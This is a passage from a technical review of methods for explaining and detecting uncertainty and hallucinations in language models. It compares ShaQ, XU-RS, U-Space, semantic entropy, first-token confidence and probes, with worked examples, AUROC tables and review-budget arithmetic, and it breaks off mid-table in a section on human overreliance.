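4. A language model groups answers that mean the same thing, so that differences in wording don't count as uncertainty.
5. The software calculates how much entropy disappears when it fixes the reading of each phrase, alone and together with others, and divides the total among the phrases.

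The division uses Shapley values, with phrases as the players:

$$\phi_k = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\; I(Y; C_k \mid x, C_A)$$

The last factor is the extra entropy that clarifying phrase $k$ removes once the phrases in $A$ are clear. Suppose that clarifying phrase 1 alone removes 0.5 bits, clarifying phrase 2 alone removes 1.0, and clarifying both removes 1.8. Phrase 1 removes 0.5 bits if it is clarified first and 0.8 if second, so it receives the average, 0.65. Phrase 2 removes 1.0 or 1.3 and receives 1.15, which brings the sum to 1.8. Leave-one-out counts only what each phrase removes when it is clarified last, which gives 0.8 and 1.3, a total of 2.1 bits.

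In this example, clarifying both phrases reduces uncertainty by more than the sum of the reductions from clarifying each alone. ShaQ cannot detect the opposite case, where clarifying one phrase partly clarifies the other, because it writes the readings independently and gives every combination equal weight. Yet Lee and colleagues use such a case to motivate the method, since "bank" is unlikely to mean a riverbank if the man is a robber. ShaQ would still query the model about a robber at a riverbank. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest filtering out combinations that make no sense.

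The main test was whether ambiguous inputs get higher totals than unambiguous ones, not whether wrong answers do. AmbigQA contains general-knowledge questions, some of which have several valid interpretations. AmbiEnt contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. ICE, an earlier method by Hou and colleagues, uses the same decomposition but gives a single score for the whole input.

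| Dataset and answering model | AUROC, ShaQ | AUROC, ICE |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, GPT-4 | 0.658 | 0.607 |
| AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 mini | 0.636 | 0.646 |
| AmbigQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.642 | 0.634 |
| AmbigQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.648 | 0.617 |
| AmbiEnt, GPT-5.4 mini | 0.777 | 0.554 |
| AmbiEnt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.720 | 0.507 |
| AmbiEnt, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.765 | 0.513 |

ShaQ did much better than ICE on AmbiEnt and about as well on AmbigQA, although the AmbiEnt test set had only 150 pairs. Replacing the Shapley values with leave-one-out lowered the AUROC to 0.50 on AmbigQA with GPT-4 and 0.49 on AmbiEnt with GPT-5.4 mini. However, the two calculations are identical when an input has only one ambiguous phrase, so such a wide gap is probably due in part to how the researchers sampled the answers.

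Neither dataset marks which phrases are ambiguous, so these figures test the total, not how ShaQ divides it among phrases. The evidence for the division is mostly anecdotal. Lee and colleagues ran ShaQ on MediTOD, a collection of staged interviews in which medical professionals play both doctor and patient. When a patient described phlegm as "pretty dark", ShaQ flagged the phrase, and the doctor then asked whether there was blood in it. The examples are persuasive, but they don't show how often doctors follow up on a flagged phrase, or how many flagged phrases were clear to both speakers.

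The results also depend on which readings the language model writes in step 2. If someone asks how old the Arlen Bridge is and all three readings count from the first train, ShaQ will find no ambiguity. If someone asks when trains first crossed the bridge, without supplying a document, and the readings include "assuming it opened in 1928" and "assuming it opened in 1931", the model's lack of information will look like ambiguity.

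ShaQ calculates total entropy by pooling the answers to the clarified questions, without using answers to the original question. A model that always counted a bridge's age from its first train would answer the original question with no uncertainty, but ShaQ could still report a total entropy of one bit. That result is useful for warning a user that the question is ambiguous, but it isn't a faithful account of the model's own uncertainty. ShaQ does have the advantage of working on closed models, because it needs only text output.

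### Explaining the width of a probability interval

An even split between two answers can mean that the evidence is balanced or that there is hardly any, and ordinary probabilities don't show which. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) uses classifiers that can distinguish the two cases because they can assign probability to a group of answers without dividing it among the individual answers.

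Suppose a classifier answering a multiple-choice question assigns 0.1 to B, 0.1 to C and 0.8 to "B or C". The probability of C is then at least 0.1 and at most 0.9. The difference, 0.8, is the credal width of C. If $m(S)$ is the probability assigned to group $S$, the width of answer $c$ is:

$$W_c = \sum_{S \ni c,\; |S| > 1} m(S)$$

A classifier that assigns all its probability to the group "A, B, C or D" gives every answer a width of 1, while one that assigns a quarter to each answer separately gives every answer a width of 0. If one chooses an answer by dividing each group's probability evenly among its members, every answer gets a probability of 0.25 under both classifiers.

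XU-RS attributes the width of the chosen answer to the words of the question. It uses Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, and the baselines here are other exam questions. Achara and colleagues tested it on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with SmolLM3-3B and Llama-2-7B. They had to give both models a new output layer and train them further, so the method doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot without these changes.

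In the main test, they blanked the token with the highest score and measured how much the width changed, in either direction. Across 100 questions per model, it changed by 0.038 more on SmolLM3 and 0.045 more on Llama than when they blanked random tokens. Both differences are statistically clear, but they are small on a scale from 0 to 1, and random choice is a weak baseline. The test also doesn't show whether a token raised or lowered the width.

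The width itself was a mediocre warning sign of wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.634 on SmolLM3 and 0.598 on Llama. A low probability for the chosen answer did better, at 0.680 and 0.671. The width is also affected by rescaling. On at least 95 per cent of questions, the new output layer produces numbers that don't form valid probabilities, so the software rescales them. If the layer produces 0.6 for "B or C" and 0.6 for A, rescaling gives C a width of 0.5. Raising the number for A to 0.9 lowers that width to 0.4. A word can therefore change the width of C just by making A more likely.

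Achara and colleagues' diagnostic checks may be more widely useful than their method. They used four invented medical cases, each with and without a test result that distinguished between two conditions. When they increased the number of samples, the ranking of tokens hardly changed, with a median correlation of 0.995. But the sum of the scores differed from the correct total by a median of 0.065, over six times the tolerance they had set. A finer calculation with Integrated Gradients fixed this.

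Attributions can also sum to the correct total and still explain the wrong difference. If the baseline is the case without the test result, the two prompts differ in length, and the software may drop, repeat or pad tokens to line them up. In one case, adding the test result lowered the width by 0.479 when both prompts were unaltered, but raised it by 0.003 relative to the lined-up baseline. The attributions summed almost perfectly to 0.003, so they accurately explained the change from the lined-up baseline, not from the original one. Comparing the model's outputs for the baseline before and after lining it up reveals the problem without any attribution.

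### Reading doubt from internal states

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) try to identify the kind of uncertainty at each point in a model's reasoning: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence or general doubt.

Their tool is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. ReDeEP and TPA, described earlier, convert middle-layer vectors directly into probabilities. This technique, the logit lens, ignores what the later layers would do to the vector. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the vector by the average effect that a small change in layer $\ell$ has on the final layer $L$, at the same position $t$ and later positions $t'$:

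$$\bar{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Suppose the middle layer's vector is (1, 1), and the later layers on average double the first number and reverse the sign of the second. The Jacobian lens decodes (2, −1), while the logit lens decodes (1, 1), which doesn't reflect the reversal. The tuned lens is instead trained to predict the model's final output from the middle layer. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) notes that the tuned lens can therefore "skip ahead" past intermediate content.

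The lens also works in reverse. For any word that is a single token, it gives a direction in the middle layer that tends to make the model more likely to produce that word. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), such directions are useful for intervening on a model, although the lens still works mainly with single tokens. Braun and colleagues build their four directions as follows:

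1. Take 61 words of doubt and 348 words of certainty from published lists, and sort them into the four categories with a text-similarity model.
2. Find each word's direction at a layer two thirds of the way through the network.
3. In each category, average the directions for doubt and subtract the average for certainty.
4. Adjust the four results so that they are at right angles to each other.

Nobody has to label correct answers or train anything. To score a response, the method projects the internal vector at the end of the model's reasoning onto the four directions and scales the four results to a combined length of 1. If the scaled results are $a_1$ to $a_4$ and the average entropy during the reasoning is $\bar{H}$, the uncertainty score is:

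$$S = \bar{H} \times \sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{4} \log^2\!\big(1 + e^{2a_c}\big)}$$

The square root is 2.63 if the vector points equally towards all four kinds of doubt, and 0.63 if it points equally away from them. With an average entropy of 0.4, the scores would be 1.05 and 0.25. Because of the scaling, a vector with only a small component along these directions can score as highly as one that lies mostly along them.

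Braun and colleagues tested the score on Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 (27 billion) and Magistral 1.1, with 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics and graduate-level subjects. The labels recorded whether the final answer was correct. These AUROCs compare only responses of similar length, since wrong answers tend to be longer:

| Score | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral 1.1 |
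|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.626 |
| Four directions alone | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| Both, multiplied | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.683 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.662 | 0.691 | 0.636 |

With length controlled for, the combined score ranked first on all three models, and once the lens is available, it adds almost no computation to producing an answer. Without that control, it still had the best average, but on Gemma it trailed a method that needs five extra runs, and on Magistral it trailed its own four directions. The score does more than detect words of doubt in the text. Counting those words gave AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.59, and on Gemma the score worked just as well on reasoning that contained none of them.

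These figures don show whether the four labels are right, because the formula treats all the directions alike. Swapping the labels "ambiguity" and "missing information" would leave every number in the table unchanged. Better evidence comes from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. In one pair, the handling charge on a shipping bill is 85 pounds in one prompt and "never recorded" in the other. Braun and colleagues averaged the difference in Qwen's internal vectors over twelve such pairs, and the lens decoded the result as words such as "cannot" and "inability". The pairs for ambiguity produced "ambiguous" and those for conflicting evidence produced "controversial", while random directions produced nothing interpretable.

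Qwen seems to represent these situations differently, but the representations overlap. The directions for ambiguity, missing information and conflicting evidence had cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.65, where 1 means the same direction. The labels for individual tokens are less convincing. When Qwen answered "Was Hamlet left-handed, and did he love Ophelia?", the method labeled "specifies" as missing information, which makes sense because the play never specifies which hand Hamlet used. It then labeled "play" as ambiguity and the closing "her" as general doubt, for no obvious reason.

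Braun and colleagues also added the directions to Qwen's internal vectors, either while it read the prompt or during 50 tokens of its reasoning. In their examples, the model then expressed doubt about simple questions. This shows that the directions can affect what the model writes, which is roughly what one would expect, since the lens builds each direction to make words of doubt more likely. It doesn't show that the same directions cause the model's doubts on ordinary questions. A more direct test would be to remove a direction when the model is already uncertain and check whether its entropy falls.

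*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an older method that follows attention instead. The method starts from the answer, finds the few earlier tokens that received the most attention, and repeats the search from those tokens until it reaches the prompt. It keeps at most ten tokens from this chain, considers likely alternatives to each, and adds up the answer's probability across the resulting versions. On three reasoning benchmarks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 24–34 percentage points with this method, compared with 38–48 for the answer's plain probability. The method was not clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.70. The chain shows which tokens the confidence estimate used, but not why the model was uncertain.

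### Testing a named cause

If a tool names a cause correctly, removing that cause should reduce the uncertainty, and removing something else should not. For the Arlen Bridge, the tests might be:

| Named cause | Change that should help | Change that should help little |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | Say which event to count from | Add another document with the same dates |
| Missing information | Supply a document that gives the date | Define "first crossed" more precisely |
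| Conflicting evidence | Correct the passage that is wrong | Delete an unrelated passage |

The second column needs careful reading because a clarification that contains the answer, such as "I mean the first train, in 1931", would reduce the uncertainty whatever had caused it.

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a stronger model attributed another model's uncertainty to ambiguity, a gap in knowledge or both. The researchers then clarified each question and measured the uncertainty again. It fell significantly where it had been attributed to ambiguity, but only modestly where it had been attributed to a knowledge gap. That pattern is hard to explain if the labels were arbitrary. The evidence would be much stronger if supplying the missing facts reduced uncertainty significantly for the knowledge gaps and only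 modestly for the ambiguous questions.

Lee and colleagues' own clarification test is less encouraging for ShaQ. They had a language model rewrite ambiguous AmbigQA questions using each method's uncertainty scores. With ShaQ's scores, the model changed the fewest words, 5.5 on average, and entropy fell the most, but only from about 0.375 to 0.337. This reduction of about a tenth suggests that either the rewriting left much of the ambiguity in place or most of the uncertainty had another cause.

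With XU-RS, the clearest causal evidence came from running the model with and without the test result. Adding the result reduced the width by 0.48 to 0.63 in all four invented cases, so its absence had caused much of the width. The attributions were far less clear. In one case, the eight tokens of the test result received 2 per cent of the total score when the baselines were other prompts, and 53 per cent with the lined-up baseline. The second figure is higher mainly because the lined-up baseline automatically gives a score of zero to every token that didn't change. Achara and colleagues also found that the invented questions contained a shortcut based on the order of the answers, so a low score for the test result could be accurate.

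Explanations in words can identify a cause of uncertainty specific enough to test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) covers fact-checking, where a model is given a claim and two pieces of evidence. Its method finds the phrases that agree or conflict, then has the model refer to them when explaining its uncertainty. If the explanation attributes the uncertainty to two reports giving different dates, a user can change one date to match the other and see whether the entropy falls. If it doesn't, the conflicting dates weren't what made the model uncertain.

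### Uncertainty about the explanation

Explanations of uncertainty are estimates. Methods that draw random samples or baselines can give different scores each time, and people rarely see how much the scores vary. In XU-RS, 1,024 baselines with 1,024 samples were not enough for a stable ranking on Llama, so Achara and colleagues had to average three such sets. They checked the average by leaving out one set at a time, but each smaller average reuses two of the same three sets, so the agreement overstates how similar a fresh calculation would be.

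Repeating a calculation can't reveal an error that every run shares. ShaQ can make such an error when it samples few answers per reading of a question. Suppose a model lacks the information to choose between 1928 and 1931, so it gives each answer half the time under every reading. The true entropy is 1 bit, and clarifying the question removes none of it. But entropy calculated from only five answers averages 0.83 bits, which is too low, because five answers can't divide evenly and sometimes all agree. Pooling the 15 answers from three readings gives an average of 0.95 bits. ShaQ would therefore attribute the difference, about 0.12 bits, to ambiguity that doesn't exist. Averaging over many repeats would make that figure look more reliable without correcting it, whereas sampling more answers per reading would reduce the error.

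Retraining a model can also change its attributions. Sarpong and Commey therefore suggest that an attribution should perhaps be a range that reflects the other models that training could have produced. They mention that disagreement among several trained models could be one way to estimate this range, but consider the right framework an open question.

For most users, the easiest check is to paraphrase the question. Suppose the building sentence receives between 55 and 65 per cent of the model's uncertainty score over ten repeats with the same wording, but between 20 and 80 per cent over ten paraphrases. The extra spread is too large to come from sampling alone, so the wording affects the model, or at least the method's measurement of it. The original score may still be accurate for the original question, but it doesn't show that the building sentence is generally what makes the model uncertain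 about the date.

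## Do explanation-based checks outperform simpler confidence measures?

An explanation-based check is worth the extra effort only if it catches bad answers that a simpler score would miss. Simpler scores come from the probabilities that the model already computes, from disagreement among its answers when the same question is asked several times, or from a small classifier trained on its internal vectors. They aren't designed to show what an answer depended on.

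### Scores from a single answer

Every extra token lowers an answer's probability, so people often average its tokens' log-probabilities or entropies instead. Services that return probabilities usually give only the top few candidates for each token, but that may be enough. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) averaged entropy calculated from the top 15 candidates at each token, and found that detection levelled off at about 8 to 10 candidates. On TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions, this average matched or beat SelfCheckGPT, which compares ten answers to the same question, for three of four models.

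One can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This needs only the model's text output, but how well the rating predicts correctness varies by model. In *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026), its AUROC was 0.77 to 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B and only 0.61 to 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B. A variant called P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is true.

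### Semantic entropy

Suppose someone asks when trains first crossed the Arlen Bridge, without supplying the document, and the model answers five times:

- "1928."
- "In 1928."
- "Trains first crossed it in 1928."
- "1931."
- "It was 1931."

These are five different texts, so their entropy is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits, the maximum for five answers. But they have only two meanings. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measures disagreement between meanings:

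1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question, and a language model decides whether they do.
3. Add up the probability of each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

If the service doesn't return probabilities, the share of answers in each group can stand in for them. Here the shares are 0.6 and 0.4:

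$$-(0.6 \log_2 0.6 + 0.4 \log_2 0.4) = 0.97 \text{ bits}$$

If all five answers had meant 1928, the semantic entropy would have been zero, however much the wording varied.

Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for predicting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for P(True). However, the method relies on grouping answers by meaning, which can go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the method treated these as different answers and produced a high uncertainty score.

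### The first token

Ten extra answers cost a lot of computing power, and Gabriel and Wang asked whether the uncertainty is already visible in the first token of the answer. They skip punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", take the 100 most likely candidates for the first token with any content, and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. If $H$ is the entropy of those candidates and $K$ is 100, first-token confidence is:

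$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}$$

With probabilities of 0.73 for "1928" and 0.27 for "1931", this is $1 - 0.84/6.64 = 0.87$.

They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions. The models had no documents to consult. These are the average AUROCs for predicting whether an answer was correct:

| | First token | Agreement in meaning, ten samples | Agreement in wording, ten samples | Stated confidence |
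|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.834 | 0.705 |
| TriviaQA | 0.764 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.695 |
| Both | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.791 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence had a statistically significant advantage over agreement in meaning in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so "matches or slightly exceeds" is a fair description. It also takes one generation instead of eleven. Combining the two measures raised the AUROC by only another 0.021 on average.

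The baseline here was the share of samples that agreed with the main answer, which is closely related to semantic entropy but not the same measure. The test also gave this baseline little opportunity to do well. Comparing meanings was hardly better than comparing exact wordings, presumably because short answers leave little room for rephrasing. Farquhar and colleagues used sentence-length answers, whose wording varies more, so the two results don't conflict.

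The first-token method is poorly suited to longer answers. In "Trains first crossed the Arlen Bridge in 1928", the first token with content is "Trains", and its probability doesn't measure the model's confidence in the date. Gabriel and Wang limit their conclusions to short factual answers. They also used 100 candidates and tested no other number, whereas services that return probabilities typically return at most about 20.

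### Probes on hidden states

A probe can be trained on labelled examples to detect bad answers from a model's internal vectors, but it doesn't explain why an answer is bad. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) compared probes with average log-probability on three models in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* On TriviaQA, a probe that averaged the vectors of several tokens scored 0.77 to 0.82, almost the same as log-probability. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions, the probe scored 0.73 to 0.76 and log-probability scored 0.55 to 0.60.

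Farquhar and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.687, much lower than that of semantic entropy. But it read only the final layer, and Zhou and colleagues found that middle layers usually worked best. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains its probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. This avoids the need for labelled answers, but even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss whatever semantic entropy misses.

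Most probes need access to the internals of the model that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) avoids this by giving the source, question and finished answer to a separate open model and training a probe on that model's vectors. The answer can then come from any model, including a closed one. Trained on 15,090 labelled responses, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth, depending on which open model read the answer. Asking the same open models directly whether the response contained anything unsupported gave 0.418 to 0.728. Some of that gap must come from training, since the models were given no labelled examples for the direct question.

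### Same model, same data

AUROCs from different studies usually can't settle which check is better, because the models, questions and labels differ. The most direct test of an explanation-based detector against a simple one comes from Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They ran ReDeEP, which compares the influence of the document with that of the FFNs, alongside a linear probe on Llama-2-7B's responses in RAGTruth:

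| Task | ReDeEP | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Turning data into text | 0.395 | 0.656 |
| Question answering | 0.636 | 0.690 |
| Summarisation | 0.577 | 0.638 |
| All three together | 0.732 | 0.795 |

Both detectors score higher on the combined data than on any single task. Annotators found hallucinations in 86 per cent of the data-to-text responses but in only about half of the others, so a detector can raise its score just by recognising the task. A rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else scored 0.712, close to ReDeEP's score. The probe's figures are for its best layer, which may slightly overstate its performance, but ReDeEP needed tuning too.

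By contrast, the reader-model probe still performs well within each task, scoring 0.770 to 0.880. Rathmayr and colleagues also tested a detector that uses only the text, which scored 0.864 across all tasks combined. Averaging its score with the probe's raised this to 0.924. Neither method traces how the model produced its answer.

Explanation-based checks outperformed simpler confidence measures in some comparisons but not all. Circuit-based Reasoning Verification clearly beat both probability scores and probes on arithmetic steps, and U-Space slightly beat average entropy on answers of similar length. But the width of XU-RS's probability interval was a worse warning sign than a low probability for the chosen answer. These studies show no consistent advantage that would justify tracing a model's internals just to rank answers by risk.

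There is no fair comparison for other methods. TPA's 0.787 on Llama-2-7B is close to the linear probe's 0.795, but the figures come from separate studies. On TriviaQA, attention divergence scored 0.84 to 0.85 and first-token confidence scored 0.73 to 0.79, but they were tested on different models, and only attention divergence used training labels.

The practical differences are easier to compare:

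| Check | Access needed | Extra model runs | Labelled examples | Best-supported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | Token probabilities | None | None | Short factual answers |
| First-token confidence | Probabilities for one token | None | None | Short factual answers, as a first filter |
| Semantic entropy | Text alone, in its simpler form | About 10, plus comparisons of meaning | None | Sentence-length factual answers from closed models |
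| Stated confidence | Text alone | None, or one short one | None | A fallback, after testing on the model in use |
| Probe on the answering model | Internal vectors | None | Hundreds or more | One model and one kind of question |
| Probe on a reader model | Source and answer, plus any open model | One, on the reader | About 15,000 in the main test | Grounding, including answers from closed models |
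| ReDeEP, TPA | Internal activations | A pass over the answer, or more | Needed for tuning or training | Research on grounding in a known model |
| ContextCite with a support check | Probability of a fixed answer | 32 to 256, plus the check | None | Finding the passage to read |
| Circuit-based Reasoning Verification | Weights and trained transcoders | A graph for every step | Thousands of steps | Research on reasoning errors |

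The best choice depends heavily on the task. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) ranked 46 uncertainty measures on three models and four datasets. For any one model, the rankings on different datasets were only weakly related, with an average rank correlation of 0.09 to 0.13. Most measures worked at least moderately well on short factual questions, but many were close to chance on RAGTruth, where the labels record whether answers are grounded in the source text.

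### Long answers, doubtful labels and new domains

Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, so a detector may be measuring length. On Llama-2-13B's responses in RAGTruth, Agnimo and colleagues found hallucinations in 27 per cent of the shortest fifth and 85 per cent of the longest. Counting tokens gave an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 measures they tested. The best of those, an attention-based score, reached 0.69.

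Length is a legitimate warning sign if longer answers really are worse, but a complicated detector should add something to it. Comparing answers of similar length tests whether it does. When answers were split into fifths by length, token count performed near chance within each fifth. The attention-based score's performance ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 and was better on longer responses, so the score carried some information beyond length.

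Answer length can also make the labels wrong. Many studies label an answer as correct or incorrect by its word overlap with a reference answer, measured by ROUGE-L. If the reference is "1931" and the model writes "Trains first crossed the Arlen Bridge in 1931", one word in eight matches. The ROUGE-L score is 0.22, so with the common cut-off of 0.3 the correct answer is labelled incorrect. A detector that flags long answers as likely errors then scores higher for flagging this one.

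*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows why labelling errors that share a bias with a detector are worse than random ones. Random errors pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5, but errors that share a bias with a detector favour or penalise that one. The effect can be large. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a score based on average token probability had an AUROC of 0.852 on one dataset with ROUGE labels and 0.584 when a language model judged the same answers.

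Language models judge answers more accurately than word overlap does, but they also make mistakes. When the judge in *The Illusion of Progress* marked an answer wrong, people agreed 74 per cent of the time. That sample was chosen to include many cases where the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so it was probably harder than usual. Moslonka and colleagues' judge matched human labels on 95.7 per cent of 1,333 answers. Santilli and colleagues warn against using one model as both judge and detector, because it may make the same errors in both roles. Gabriel and Wang's study has a mild version of this problem, since a larger Qwen model judged the answers of all three models, including a smaller Qwen model.

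Detectors can also fail when the questions change. Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. All five scored between 0.48 and 0.55. *ICR Probe* (2025) reports better results, with scores of at least 0.66 on datasets its probe was not trained on.

A detector can do worse on new data because the data are harder, rather than because it learned the wrong thing. Moslonka and colleagues also trained a version of their entropy score on TriviaQA, and its AUROC fell by an average of 15 points out of 100 when they tested it on another set of questions. The untrained version's AUROC fell by 12. Most of the drop therefore seems to reflect harder data, and the trained version was still better than the untrained one.

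### Confident errors and misleading context

If a model gives the wrong date a probability of 0.99, its first-token confidence is 0.99 and its entropy is close to zero. Five sampled answers would probably all be 1928, so the semantic entropy would be zero. Every measure based on the spread of the model's answers misses this error, and taking more samples doesn't help. Alansari and Luqman list such cases among the main weaknesses of uncertainty-based detection. Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect arbitrary errors, where the answer changes from one sample to the next, and explicitly exclude falsehoods that a model has learned consistently.

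This probably explains the TruthfulQA results, where log-probability was only slightly better than guessing. A probe can do better because its labelled training data includes confident errors. Another score, computed from the raw logits, beat the probe on one model with 0.790 but reached only 0.541 on another.

Misleading context produces confident errors even on questions the model would otherwise answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible falsehoods. They then looked at questions that the models mostly answered correctly without a passage but mostly got wrong with the false one. On these questions, their measure of uncertainty shifted towards lower values in all three models, even though the false passages contradicted what the models had learned in training.

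Their comparison of probes used questions without added passages, so it doesn't show that probes would catch these errors. A grounding detector probably wouldn't flag them, because the false passage supports the answer. As with the misprinted date, context attribution has the advantage of pointing to the passage that needs checking.

The misread building sentence is different because the correct date is in the document. A detector given both texts might catch the error without an attribution, even if the model's confidence in "1928" is very high.

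### Calibration and selective answering

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of errors. If a calibrated detector gives a group of answers a 20 per cent risk of error, 20 per cent of them are wrong. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual error rates across bands of answers with similar scores. If a detector gives 100 answers a risk of 10 per cent and 30 are wrong, the gap for that band is 0.20.

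Calibration can fail when the error rate changes, even if the detector separates good answers from bad ones as well as before. If a detector is calibrated on data where 35 per cent of answers are bad, but only 10 per cent are bad in use, an answer with a score of 0.5 has about a 17 per cent chance of being bad. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes had calibration errors of 0.07 to 0.09 on RAGTruth as a whole, where 35 per cent of responses contain hallucinations. For the two models that hallucinated in about 10 per cent of responses, the probe's F1 score at a cut-off of 0.5 was about 0.40, compared with 0.76 overall.

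Selective answering uses the score to decide which answers to withhold. The system might instead say that it doesn't know, search for more information or pass the question to a person. Farquhar and colleagues measure the benefit by withholding the most uncertain answers and calculating the accuracy of the rest. They repeat this for every cut-off and take the area under the resulting curve. Unlike AUROC, this area depends on the model's overall accuracy, so it is a poor way to compare detectors across models.

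### Setting the threshold by the review budget

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A detector catches 80 per cent of the wrong answers and raises a false alarm on 20 per cent of the right ones. It flags $0.8 \times 50 = 40$ wrong answers and $0.2 \times 950 = 190$ right ones, so only 17 per cent of the 230 flagged answers are wrong. Withholding all 230 would raise accuracy from 95 per cent to 98.7 per cent on the 770 answers that remain, but 190 right answers would be lost.

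If people review the flagged answers instead, the threshold should depend on how many they can check. With time for 100 reviews, they should take the 100 answers with the highest risk scores, not the first 100 of the 230. A detector with an AUROC of about 0.87 might give these results at three thresholds:

| Answers reviewed | Wrong answers among them | Wrong answers missed | Extra reviews per extra error found |
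|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 230 | 40 | 10 | 13 |
| 500 | 48 | 2 | 34 |

A random sample of 100 answers would contain about five errors, so the detector is useful even with a small budget. The last column helps readers decide whether a larger budget is worthwhile. If each review costs £2 and each missed error costs £50, going from 100 to 230 reviews saves money because it costs £26 per extra error found, but going on to 500 loses money because it costs about £68 per extra error. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error they see.

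A detector with a lower AUROC can be better if it finds more errors within the review budget, because AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Comparing two detectors means labeling a sample of answers from the application and counting how many errors each detector ranks in the top 100 per 1,000.

The threshold also needs checking when the model or the questions change. If the number of wrong answers falls from 50 to 10, the original threshold flags 8 wrong answers and 198 right ones. The reviewers' workload hardly changes, but only 4 per cent of the answers they check are now wrong.

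## Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

Reviewing flagged answers only pays off if the reviewers recognise errors when they see them. An explanation might help them do so, or it might persuade them that a wrong answer is right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, sort people's decisions as follows:

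| | Person accepts the answer | Person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Answer is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

On the bridge question, accepting the wrong answer, "1928", would be overreliance, and rejecting the right one, "1931", would be underreliance. If an explanation makes people accept more right and wrong answers alike, and most answers are right, their average accuracy can rise even though they miss more errors. Studies therefore need to look at right and wrong answers separately.

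The table classifies each decision by its outcome. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes this from evaluating the person's strategy. Accepting every answer from a tool that is right 99 per cent of the time may be a sensible strategy, even though it sometimes leads to overreliance.

### Early experiments

Many older studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have improved their decisions.

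In one study, 1,626 crowd workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test, with help from AI systems about as accurate as people. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw highlights on the words that mattered most according to LIME, or a short argument written by an expert. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, accuracy was 88 per cent with LIME's highlights and 89 per cent without them. When the AI was wrong, explaining its recommendation lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the logic questions, but raised it on the book reviews, where people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes.

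Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowd workers judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Participants who read GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation were right 74 per cent of the time, and those who read ten Wikipedia passages were right 73 per cent of the time. The near-tie hides a large difference:

| Help given | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
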